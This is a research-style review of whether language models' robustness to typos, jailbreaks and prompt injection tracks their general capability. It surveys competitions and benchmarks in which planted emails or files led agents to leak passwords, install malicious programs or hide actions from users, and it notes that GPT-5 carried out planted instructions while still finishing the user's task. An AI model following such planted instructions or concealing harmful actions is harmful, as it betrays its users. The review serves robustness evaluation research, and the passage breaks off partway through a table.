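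Which model is more robust depends on the measure. The first is more accurate after the typos, but the second lost fewer points (12, compared with 18). Both kept the same share of their correct answers, and only this measure matches the idea that typos did both models the same proportional harm.

Even the share kept can mislead when guessing is easy. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% with or without typos, and so appears perfectly robust. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a study of corrupted text, corrects for this by measuring how much of its above-chance performance a model retains:

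R = 100 × (accuracy after the changes − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

A model that falls from 40% to 37% keeps 92.5% of its accuracy, but only 80% of what it had above chance.

Dividing by clean accuracy creates a different problem, because clean accuracy is measured on one particular wording. A model that happens to do unusually well on that wording will seem to lose a lot when the wording changes. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) compared seven open models' scores on the original wording of eight tasks with their averages over many rewordings. The original wording gave a biased estimate in 38 of the 56 comparisons, by up to 15 points in either direction.

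It is possible to work out how much correlation the overlap creates by itself. Suppose the share of answers that survive has nothing to do with clean accuracy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy after the changes (both as logarithms) is:

1 / √(1 + (s/c)²)

Here c is the standard deviation of log clean accuracy across the panel, and s is the standard deviation of the log of the share of accuracy that survives. If c and s are equal, the correlation is 0.71. If c is twice s, it is 0.89. Both exceed 0.675, even though the surviving share is unrelated to clean accuracy in this example.

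AdvGLUE++ may be a case of this. If survival were unrelated to capability and varied as much as clean accuracy, GLUE's correlation of 0.617 should shrink to about 0.617 × 0.71, or 0.44. The actual correlation is 0.458. A positive correlation of this size is therefore not evidence that survival was related to capability, though it doesn't prove that the two were unrelated.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison known as HELM, reports strong correlations between accuracy and robustness across all its scenarios. These correlations call for the same caution, because HELM defines robustness as worst-case accuracy over a set of changes such as typos, which makes accuracy part of the measure. Even so, there were striking exceptions. In one case, the third most accurate model fell to 38.9% accuracy when the questions changed.

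Jailbreak scores have no such overlap, since even an inaccurate model can refuse a harmful request.

### Questions that fooled older models

ANLI has no clean version to compare with. It consists of questions about whether one statement follows from another, selected because they fooled the best models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa. This selection is a form of adversarial filtering.

Stanford AIMS Lab cites adversarial filtering by Zellers and colleagues (2019) as its real-world evidence. That work produced HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model must pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. The wrong continuations are adversarially generated to look plausible (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*).

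If a test keeps only the questions that one model got wrong, that model's score on the test is guaranteed to diverge from its accuracy. Suppose the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the test's creators keep the 30 it missed. It scores 0% on those 30. Another model that also scores 70% on the full set but makes unrelated mistakes should get about 21 of the 30 right, which is again 70%. A later model with 95% accuracy should get 28 or 29. In practice, models share many mistakes, so the filtered questions will be harder than average for most of them, but more accurate models will still tend to score higher.

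A test set filtered to be hard for a particular model becomes mostly a difficult accuracy test once that model is out of date. Ren and colleagues used HellaSwag as one of their 12 *capability* benchmarks, and its correlation with the overall capability score is 0.849 in chat models and 0.937 in base models. These figures are somewhat inflated because HellaSwag is part of that score. ANLI is not part of it, and its correlation was still 0.815. The correlation was 0.979 for ImageNet-A, which also consists of examples chosen because vision models found them hard. Ren and colleagues suggest that such tests may have measured something distinct in earlier models but no longer do.

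This could also help explain why the correlation with capability was lower for AdvGLUE++ than for AdvGLUE. AdvGLUE used changes aimed at BERT and RoBERTa, while AdvGLUE++ used changes aimed at the more recent Alpaca and Vicuna, which are much more closely related to the chat models in the panel.

HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence for a lasting robustness dimension. It shows that people can find questions on which a chosen model does much worse than usual, but not that models which do well on those questions share a general ability to withstand attacks.

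### Does the more accurate model stay ahead?

Several newer studies reworded benchmark questions and checked whether the ranking of models changed. Lunardi and colleagues generated five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks and tested 34 models on them. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking stayed fairly stable.

Given the overlap, we would expect a stable ranking for this panel. Average clean accuracy ranged from 87% for Mistral Large to 24% for six models that did no better than guessing. When models are that far apart, paraphrasing would have to cause a very large drop in accuracy to reorder them, and it could hardly lower the scores of models that were already guessing.

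The ranking is less stable when the models' scores are closer together. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models before and after changes such as typos, extra spaces and stray quotation marks. A single type of change altered their order in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two neighbouring models counts, though, and that still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the average rank correlations ranged from 0.63 for some kinds of padding around the question to 0.91 for the mildest changes to spacing and words.

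They also measured how many points each model lost, and included two commercial models. The figures below are averages of the worst result from each of four groups of changes, across six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 |
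| Qwen 3 8B | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 |

Larger models tend to be slightly more robust, but the smallest Qwen model lost less accuracy than the next larger one, and GPT-5 lost more than three of the open models despite its high clean accuracy.

Romanou and colleagues conclude that robustness is "a distinct axis of model behavior", mainly because changes in wording account for about half the variation in most open models' results and over a quarter in the commercial models'. They calculated this by splitting the variation in each model's right and wrong answers into two parts. One part comes from some questions being consistently harder than others, and the other comes from the model getting the same question right in one wording and wrong in another.

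That shows how brittle each model is, but not that brittleness is separate from accuracy *across* models. Even if wording caused half the variation in every model, the most accurate model could still be the least brittle. Their table of points lost is better evidence, because it shows that stronger models don't reliably lose fewer.

Other typo tests also suggest that more accurate models are not reliably more robust. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), the standard version of GPT-5.4 had the highest clean accuracy, 90.8%, without a matching gain in robustness. Its Thinking mode had almost the same clean accuracy but lost 14.7 points to simulated keyboard errors, the most of any leading system tested. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports relative losses for seven models under random changes, from 6.9% for GPT-5-nano to 35.7% for the small Gemma-2-2B. A Gemini model lost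 22.3%, while the tiny Llama 3.2 1B lost only 10%. The Llama result may partly be a floor effect, since a weak model's score has less room to fall.

### Easy tasks and accurate models

The best case for treating robustness as part of accuracy comes from Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question had 24 versions, which combined paraphrases, different numbers of worked examples, random characters and different output randomness settings. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

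Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this consistency. Making fewer errors automatically raises consistency, but that explains only part of the result. On IMDB film reviews, where accuracy was 95% to 97%, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions, compared with the 33% to 54% expected if their errors were independent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from mastering a task, and that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring it separately.

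But the 92.4% mostly reflects differences between tasks, not between models. It comes from 54 model-dataset pairs, and average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Going by the paper's accuracy table, about 87% of the variation in accuracy is between datasets. So the finding is mainly that models are more consistent on easy tasks. Somebody choosing between two models for the same task needs to know instead whether the more accurate one is also more consistent.

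Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by about one point, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reprint scores for 14 models on two datasets from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. The rank correlation between accuracy and robustness is 0.93 on WikiTableQuestions but 0.38 on FinQA, which covers financial tables. Much of the difference comes from Llama 3.1 8B. It answered 4% of the FinQA questions correctly but got the highest robustness score, because a model that gets every version of a question wrong is scored as perfectly consistent. Without it, the FinQA correlation is 0.74.

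All these changes were mild. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks.

### The share that models keep

The most useful recent data come from *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten leading models as agents that carried out tasks with software tools instead of just answering questions. It used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves jobs that span several applications.

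Each task had 12 altered versions, made by removing information, adding irrelevant information or inserting errors. The changes affected the user's request, the instructions for the procedure, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Every altered task was still solvable, though the agent sometimes had to ask the user for a missing detail.

Xu and colleagues measured the relative loss, so that weak models wouldn't look robust merely because they had less to lose. They also give the clean and altered scores, which makes it possible to calculate both kinds of correlation:

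| Benchmark | Clean score and score after changes | Clean score and share kept |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 0.65 | −0.13 |
| Toolathlon | 0.98 | 0.77 |

On APEX-Agents, the share of its clean score that a model kept had almost no relation to the clean score itself. Clean scores and scores on the robustness test still had a correlation of 0.65, so a researcher who looked only at the scores might conclude that robustness is largely a matter of accuracy. The overlap between the two scores accounts for nearly all of that correlation. Clean scores and shares kept vary by similar amounts on this benchmark, so the formula gives a correlation of about 0.7 even if they are unrelated.

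DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents and fell from 88.0 to 47.0, while Kimi-K3 had the lowest and fell only from 40.0 to 39.0. Xu and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's failures on the two benchmarks, all on tasks it had completed in the clean version. In 27 of them, its reasoning contained no explicit sign that anything might be wrong.

On Toolathlon, by contrast, models with higher clean scores kept a larger share of those scores. Xu and colleagues also compared the losses with a separate index of general capability, which avoids using the clean score twice. The rank correlation between capability and the share kept works out to about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. Neither correlation is statistically significant with ten models.

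These results give no sign of a general robustness to perturbation that models carry from task to task. A model with a general ability to cope with altered information should keep a large share on both benchmarks, but the rank correlation between the two sets of shares is only 0.05. GLM-5.2, for example, was in the middle of the range on APEX-Agents but lost the most on Toolathlon. Some of this is noise, since each benchmark had 25 clean tasks.

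### Attacks fitted to a particular model

The previous studies made the same changes for every model, or at least didn't design them around any one model's weaknesses. When attackers tailor their changes to the model, the share of correct answers that survives can vary greatly between models, so clean accuracy predicts the final score much less well.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* reports results for seven small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Two write out their reasoning in words, and the other five are latent reasoning models, which do their intermediate steps in internal numbers. The attackers had full access to each model and tailored their changes to it.

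| Model | Reasoning | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Written | 77.3% | 61.4% | 79% |
| CODI | Latent | 56.0% | 3.9% | 7% |
| PCCoT | Latent | 48.3% | 1.1% | 2% |
| SIM-CoT | Latent | 42.7% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Written | 40.7% | 25.3% | 62% |
| CoLaR | Latent | 27.3% | 0.2% | 1% |
| RoT | Latent | 24.3% | 4.2% | 17% |

CODI beats Llama 3.2 by 15 points on the ordinary problems but loses to it by 21 under attack. Across the panel, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is 0.32, which would count as low by the standard of Ren and colleagues. In this panel, how a model reasons is a better guide to its accuracy under attack than its clean accuracy is. But the panel consists of seven small research models, five of which share an unusual design, so ordinary chatbots could well show a higher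 correlation.

Attackers can also choose changes that hurt one model but not others. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, tried this on 285 MMLU questions with three open models of similar size. Under ordinary attacks, the target's loss rarely differed from the others' by more than 5 points. When they searched for changes that would make only the target answer wrongly, they could alter the models' ranking.

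A fixed set of altered questions can unintentionally have the same bias if its creators developed it against one of the models being compared. That model's low score would then reduce the correlation between accuracy and robustness, even though the score would be poor evidence of how the model performs on changes designed against other models.

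## Are more capable models harder to jailbreak or hijack?

On most of the evidence since 2025, more capable models are slightly harder to jailbreak or hijack, but not reliably enough to pick a secure model by its benchmark scores. In three large tests of jailbreaks, prompt injections or both, the correlation between capability and robustness was about 0.3, and none of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. In a fourth study, where language models did the attacking, more capable models were much harder to break.

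A more capable model may be better at noticing that someone is trying to trick it, but it may also be better at carrying out what the attacker wants, as probably happened with the base models in 2024.

Most of the newer studies correlate capability with attack *success*, so a negative correlation means that more capable models are harder to attack. In the 2024 figures from Ren and colleagues, it means the opposite.

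### The 2025 agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. Its sponsors included several leading developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs. In one, the model was a medical clerk that must not reveal other patients' records. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and didn't know which model they were attacking.

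Attackers in the competition could type their attacks into the chat or hide them in material the model would read. On average, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and hidden ones, known as prompt injections, 27.1%. An overall score from this competition therefore combines robustness to jailbreaks with robustness to prompt injection.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. They plotted the replayed attacks' average success rate on each model against the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be less vulnerable, and the researchers call the negative correlation "non-negligible". But they also point to exceptions, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness, and GPT-4.5,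 which was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. They conclude that there is little or no consistent relationship between capability and robustness.

The size of the correlation between capability and robustness is more informative than a few exceptions, which any imperfect correlation has. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots robustness against GPQA scores and reports an R² of 0.097, so capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. That corresponds to a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.31. R² doesn't show the direction of the trend, but Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, describes it as positive, with more capable models a bit more robust.

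The "limited correlation" in the paper and the 0.097 in the government report are one finding. AISI took its attacks from the same competition and refers readers to its joint paper with Gray Swan for the method.

The correlation estimate is also imprecise. If the plot covers all 19 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, so the true correlation could be zero or almost as high as the 0.675 typical between two capability benchmarks.

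The result also depends on what counts as robust, and the 0.31 is based on how often attacks work. A single replayed attack made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, and with ten attempts the rate approached 100% for most of them. If testers had measured only whether a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, nearly every model would have had the same score, and capability couldn't have correlated with it.

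### The competition with hidden instructions only

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition that covered only prompt injection. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In the 41 scenarios, the models used software tools, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen.

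In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a comment in a file. To succeed, the attacker usually had to make the model take a specific harmful action and hide it from the user. For instance, an assistant sorting emails might mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave the deadline out of its summary. A program checked for the action in most scenarios, and a language model judged whether the final reply gave any sign of it.

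Attackers had more information than they usually would in real life. They could read the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. The success rates are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often real attacks work.

The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their correlation with scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, was −0.31 (p = 0.30), so more capable models were again slightly harder to attack. The correlation is the same size as in the 2025 competition, but this is a coincidence because the two results come from different models, attacks and scenarios.

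With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 in size to be statistically significant. The 95% interval here is about −0.74 to 0.29. "Weak" fairly describes the correlation in these 13 models, but the data are compatible with a strong relationship in models generally.

Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training affect its resistance to attack more than its capability does. Their best evidence is that attack success rates differed widely between models with similar exam scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. The Claude and GPT models resisted attacks better than most others, and models in the same family had similar attack success rates.

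Within a model family, however, capability may improve robustness. The attack success rate was 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than its Nova 1 Premier. Even if this pattern held in every family, it could nearly disappear across the full panel if some developers put much more work into security than others with equally capable models. But the evidence for the pattern here comes from only five models.

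Two features of the design make the correlation harder to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for most models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The exam scores came from other sources, mostly the research group Epoch AI, so a model's score may reflect a different reasoning setting from the one attackers faced.

The second problem is that the models didn't all face the same scenarios. Three couldn't process images, so they skipped the computer-operation scenarios. Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate came from those scenarios, where 16.2% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 8.9% when it used tools. Gemini would still have ranked last without them, but by a much smaller margin.

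### INFUSE

In both competitions, people chose which models to attack and adapted their attacks. A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks avoids uneven effort across models, though it can't show what a determined attacker would achieve. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark for prompt injection.

They gave 19 models a command line and 40 computing tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software. They also wrote 56 attacks, each with a harmful goal such as leaking passwords or installing a malicious program, and planted them in files, settings and other material the models would come across while working. This produced 26,220 attacked runs without any added defence. A language model read each run and judged whether the attack had influenced what the tested model did. By this measure, the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% for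 Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The direction is the same as in the competitions. However, the calculation appears to include only 16 of the 19 models, because the accompanying plot omits GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. With 16 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.25.

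The missing models include two of the most capable. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, well above average, so including it would probably have weakened the negative correlation. Including GPT-5.4, at 12.6%, would probably have strengthened it.

Sonnet 4.6 also probably makes the correlation look more negative than it should. It is one of the stronger models plotted and had the lowest success rate, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that rate as robustness, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short.

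Performance on ordinary tasks is another measure of capability, and using it avoids the missing data. Nguyen and colleagues ran 18 of the models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, on the same 40 tasks without attacks and checked the results with automatic tests. The correlation between the share of tasks a model passed and the success rate of attacks against it works out to 0.03, or 0.16 without Sonnet 4.6. By this measure, more capable models were no harder to hijack.

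The result changes again with the definition of a successful attack. Besides the judge's verdict, Nguyen and colleagues report a second success rate, based on automatic checks for traces of the attack, such as a stolen file or an altered password. The correlation between this rate and tasks passed is 0.53, so by this measure the more capable models tended to be *easier* to attack. A likely reason is that a weak agent may try to follow a malicious instruction but fail, leaving no trace. Part of the correlation may also be spurious, since an agent that gets more work done has more chances to do something harmless that the checks wrongly count as an attack.

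Neither measure is clearly better. The judge's verdict is closer to what most people mean by robustness, which is whether the model fell for the attack, while the traces better reflect the damage done. But the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs that human annotators considered compromised, in a sample weighted towards difficult cases.

Comparisons within families don't give a consistent answer either. The table shows pairs in which the second model did better on the clean tasks.

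| Models | Clean tasks passed | Attack success (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B → Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% → 22.5% | 29.9% → 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B → Gemma 3 27B | 25.0% → 27.5% | 18.7% → 13.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B → Qwen 2.5 32B | 27.5% → 32.5% | 20.9% → 25.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano → GPT-5 | 21.2% → 62.5% | 8.4% → 26.3% |

The more capable model was more robust in the first two pairs and less robust in the others. GPT-5, the most striking case, often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate part of its task and carried them out alongside the user's request, according to Nguyen and colleagues. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would often have noticed nothing wrong.

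The number of steps a model takes may predict its vulnerability better than its exam score does. Models that took more steps on the clean tasks were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.50. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared runs by the same model, longer runs were no more likely to end in compromise, which suggests that the correlation isn't simply due to longer runs exposing the agent to more planted text. It seems to reflect a difference between models, perhaps in how thoroughly they act on everything they read.

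The software around the model also matters. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked and repeated them with the same model and task in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. Some of the drop may be chance, since an attack that worked once won't always work again. But the rates in INFUSE describe a model together with its software, whereas MMLU-Pro scores describe the model alone.

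### When the attacker is another language model

The strongest evidence that capability protects a model comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They used language models to carry out the jailbreaks, so they could measure the capability of attacker and target on the same exam.

They first retrained 22 open models to stop refusing to write attacks. They then set these attackers against 29 target models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's o3, in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, using up to four automated methods with as many as 25 tries per request. A request counted as a success if any try worked.

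Stronger attackers broke more models. The success rate fell slowly as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached the strongest attacker's, about 62%, and fell rapidly once the target scored higher. A curve based on the target's capability explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it. The corresponding figure for AISI's competition data was about 10%.

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that success depends on the capability *gap* between attacker and target. To measure the gap, they turn each MMLU-Pro score p into a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The gap, δ, is the attacker's logit minus the target's. Their median curve across targets is then:

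attack success = σ(1.73δ − 0.79)

σ is the same logistic function as in item response theory. For two equally capable models, δ is 0 and the predicted success rate is σ(−0.79), or 31%. The table applies the formula to an attacker as good as the best one in the study and to a human attacker, whom Panfilov and colleagues assume to be equivalent to a model scoring 89.8%.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Attacker at 62% | Human, assumed to be at 89.8% |
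|---|---|---|
| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 75% | 14% | 75% |
| 85% | 5% | 49% |
| 95% | 1% | 11% |

The first column shows why the study found such a strong relationship. Every leading commercial target was more capable than every attacker, so those targets were on the part of the curve where attacks mostly fail. The weakest targets were on the part where attacks often succeed. A test with weak attackers separates capable models from incapable ones very well, but it can't show which of the capable models would withstand a better attacker.

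### Why skilled people find a weaker pattern

The formula predicts that capability still matters against people, with a human's success rate falling from 89% against a target at 62% to 49% against one at 85%. If it is right, the competitions should have shown a clear trend. Several differences between the studies could explain why the trend was so faint.

The competitions mostly tested leading models of their time, which differ much less in capability than the models in a panel that starts with Llama 3.2 1B. The formula predicts that human success falls from 64% against a target scoring 80% to 38% against one scoring 88%. Differences in safety training can easily hide an effect of that size. In the 2026 competition, the highest success rate was 17 times the lowest.

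Panfilov and colleagues also left the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B out of the fit that explained 83% of the variation. All four were much more robust than expected from their capability. The researchers suggest that Llama 2's training made it refuse too readily, even when requests were harmless, and that Llama 3 8B had been trained to resist attacks. These four models are evidence that robustness can vary independently of capability, although leaving out outliers is reasonable when the aim is to describe how most models behave.

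An exam score of 89.8% also describes a human attacker poorly. The participants could see what worked, reuse it on other models and keep going for weeks. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people carry what they learn from one harmful request to the next, while their automated attackers started afresh each time. If skilled attackers improve during a competition, the effective gap is larger than the gap used in the formula, and even the most capable targets may be on the part of the curve where attacks often succeed.

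Panfilov and colleagues also gave every target the safety instructions that came with Llama 2, so that all of them would start from a similar standard. Following such instructions under attack depends partly on capability, so adding them could have made capable models look more robust than they would have otherwise.

The studies also used different kinds of attack. Panfilov and colleagues tested only jailbreaks, the 2026 competition and INFUSE tested only prompt injection, and the 2025 competition mixed the two. Recognising a suspicious request from a user may depend more on capability than ignoring a command in a file does. These studies can't show whether it does, because none ran both kinds of attack separately on the same models and correlated each with capability.

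Results from another developer suggest that robustness to prompt injection can also correlate strongly with capability if the attack is simple enough. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 11 open models on two sets of tasks. In every attacked run, the testers planted the same message, based on a publicly available template. The rank correlation between the share of tasks a model completed when not under attack and its robustness works out to 0.80 on the first set and 0.55 on the second. Only the first correlation is statistically significant.

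Reflection states that its results apply to one fixed attack, not to attackers who adapt. Developers can train against a public attack, and those who build the most capable models may also be the most likely to do so. But such training can't be the whole explanation, since INFUSE also used a fixed list of attacks and found only a weak relationship.

### Capability or effort?

AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into it. Its best evidence is how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI attributes such gains to extra safeguards, including safety training and separate programs that monitor the conversation.

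Davies reports that breaking a single model took about five hours for requests related to biological weapons but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Developers had concentrated their defences on biology. Some of those defences sit outside the model, so these times reflect the security of the whole product. Dziemian and colleagues, by contrast, asked developers to switch off external filters.

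The effort explanation could also account for the small positive correlations between capability and robustness. Newer models tend to be more capable, and they also get newer security training. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that prompt-injection success rates fell over time as training methods improved. A correlation of 0.3 could therefore arise even if capability itself offered no protection. Panfilov and colleagues' data have the same problem, since their most capable targets were also recent commercial models from well-funded developers.

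AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on three leading Anthropic models. All three resisted most attacks, but for each model, at least one type of attack succeeded more than 10% of the time. The models differed mainly in how well they withstood persuasion, and much less in how well they withstood attacks that adapt to their replies. Three models are too few to show whether robustness correlates with capability.

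### Has the relationship reversed since 2024?

A positive number anywhere in the table means that more capable models were more *robust*, so the table reverses the signs from studies that measured attack success.

| Study | Attack | Attackers | Models | Correlation of capability with robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | Jailbreak | Fixed and automated | 26 | −0.28 to −0.43 |
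| Zou and colleagues, figure from AISI | Both kinds | People, then replayed | Probably 19 | 0.31 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Injection | People | 13 | 0.31 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Injection | Fixed list | 16 | 0.28 |
| Panfilov and colleagues | Jailbreak | Language models | 25 of 29 | Strongly positive (R² = 0.83) |
| Reflection | Injection | One fixed message | 11 | 0.80 and 0.55 (ranks) |

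The signs of these correlations are easy to confuse. Panfilov and colleagues describe their finding as consistent with that of Ren and colleagues, but they seem to have misread the earlier study's negative correlations as correlations with attack success. If so, the two studies disagree.

The table doesn't show that capability made models more vulnerable in 2024 and makes them safer now, because almost everything else changed too. The 2024 panel consisted of open chat models, some with very little safety training, while the later competitions mostly tested commercial models whose developers had worked on security. The attacks also moved from jailbreaks towards prompt injection.

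The studies aren't comparable even when they use the same attack method. Both Ren and colleagues and Panfilov and colleagues used TAP, an automated jailbreak. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to resist it less often, while Panfilov and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between capability and resistance in results that included TAP. Panfilov and colleagues used different target models, varied the attacking model, added safety instructions and counted the best result across attackers and methods. Any of these differences could have reversed the relationship.

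To find out whether the relationship has really changed, researchers would need to test older and newer models together, with the same attackers and rules. Repeated competitions could do this if each round kept some models from the last. Dziemian and colleagues planned quarterly rounds, and Reflection lists later ones up to August 2026 but doesn't correlate their results with capability.

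## Do fitted models find a separate robustness dimension?

The direct test would fit ordinary questions and attacks together, using answers from the same language models. A brief search turned up no study that does this, only separate analyses of capability benchmarks and of safety benchmarks. The safety benchmarks have at least two dimensions, but the clearest one is how readily a model refuses requests, which isn't quite the same as how well it withstands attacks.

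### Capability benchmarks on their own

A robustness dimension would have to be separate from the factor that ordinary benchmarks share. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, factor-analysed the results of 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. With only one factor, a loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor, so even the benchmark with the lowest loading shared about 58% of its variance with the factor.

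That result covers only those 10 benchmarks, and other tests can fall outside the factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave language models puzzles from human psychology, including one in which the model completes a pattern of shapes in an image. Scores on that puzzle had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though this figure comes from at most ten models.

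Several analyses have found more than one factor. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks, including general language understanding, reading long documents and graduate-level reasoning. Part of the difference from single-factor results comes from their rule of keeping factors with an eigenvalue above 1. Random data can pass that threshold by chance, so the rule tends to keep more factors than parallel analysis does. They also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, so a general ability couldn't show up as a correlation between them. Some of the eight factors are weak. For example, the strongest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgment is 0.38.

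In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 models from the GPT-3 era: reasoning, comprehension, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The statistical fit was poor, as one would expect with 27 tasks and so few models. Larger models scored higher on all three factors. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). This suggests that a training choice can affect two abilities differently even though size raises both. Safety training could affect robustness and accuracy differently in the same way.

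The largest analysis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), covers 4,395 models and 19 tasks from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Kearns kept five factors, the largest of which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size and disappears once the fit includes size explicitly. I don't think the results show this. Size explains only about 47% of the variation in the factor. The factor also splits, into factors with 41% and 37% of the shared variance, in a fit that rescales the scores but leaves size out. The rescaling therefore seems to have caused the split.

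Ordinary benchmarks have anywhere from one to eight factors, depending on the tasks, the panel and the rule for counting factors. An extra factor that appeared after adding attacks would therefore be unremarkable. For robustness to count as a separate dimension, attacks would have to differ more from ordinary benchmarks than those benchmarks differ from one another.

### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conducted the most thorough analysis of safety tests. They collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 questions in eight benchmarks. To analyze latent dimensions, they used the 134 models with a valid score on every question they kept. They estimated one ability per model for each benchmark, then looked for factors among the eight abilities, allowing the factors to correlate.

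| Benchmark | What it rewards | What scored the answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in altered styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
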